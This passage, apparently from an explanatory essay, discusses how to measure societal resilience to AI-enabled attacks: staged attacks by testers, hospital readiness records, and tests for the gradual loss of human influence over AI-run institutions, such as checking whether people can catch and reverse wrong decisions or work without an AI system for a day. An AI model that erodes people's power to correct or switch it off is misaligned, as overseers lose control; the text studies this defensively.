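| Share of that damage already reported by victims | No change | Falls | Usually falls |
| How serious people rate the same described incident | No change | No change | Falls |

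Staged attacks are the most useful of these, because testers know how many they made. Testers should repeat some attacks with the same methods each year to measure progress against a fixed threat, and run others with the newest AI models to see whether defences are keeping up. The audits also need to account for organisations that have closed since the first year, so that nobody mistakes their disappearance for an improvement.

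A year without attacks is hard to interpret. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests measuring the capacities that are supposed to make a society resilient, which could show whether preparation is improving before an attack happens. For hospitals, that might mean recording how long each can run on backup power and when its staff last rehearsed.

None of these measurements would detect the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. To detect it, investigators could submit deliberately wrong decisions to the appeals process and see how often a person notices and has the power to reverse them. They could also switch an AI system off for a day, with warning, and see whether the staff can still do its work. If fraud is down but the institution fails both tests, it has become harder to attack and also harder for people to correct.
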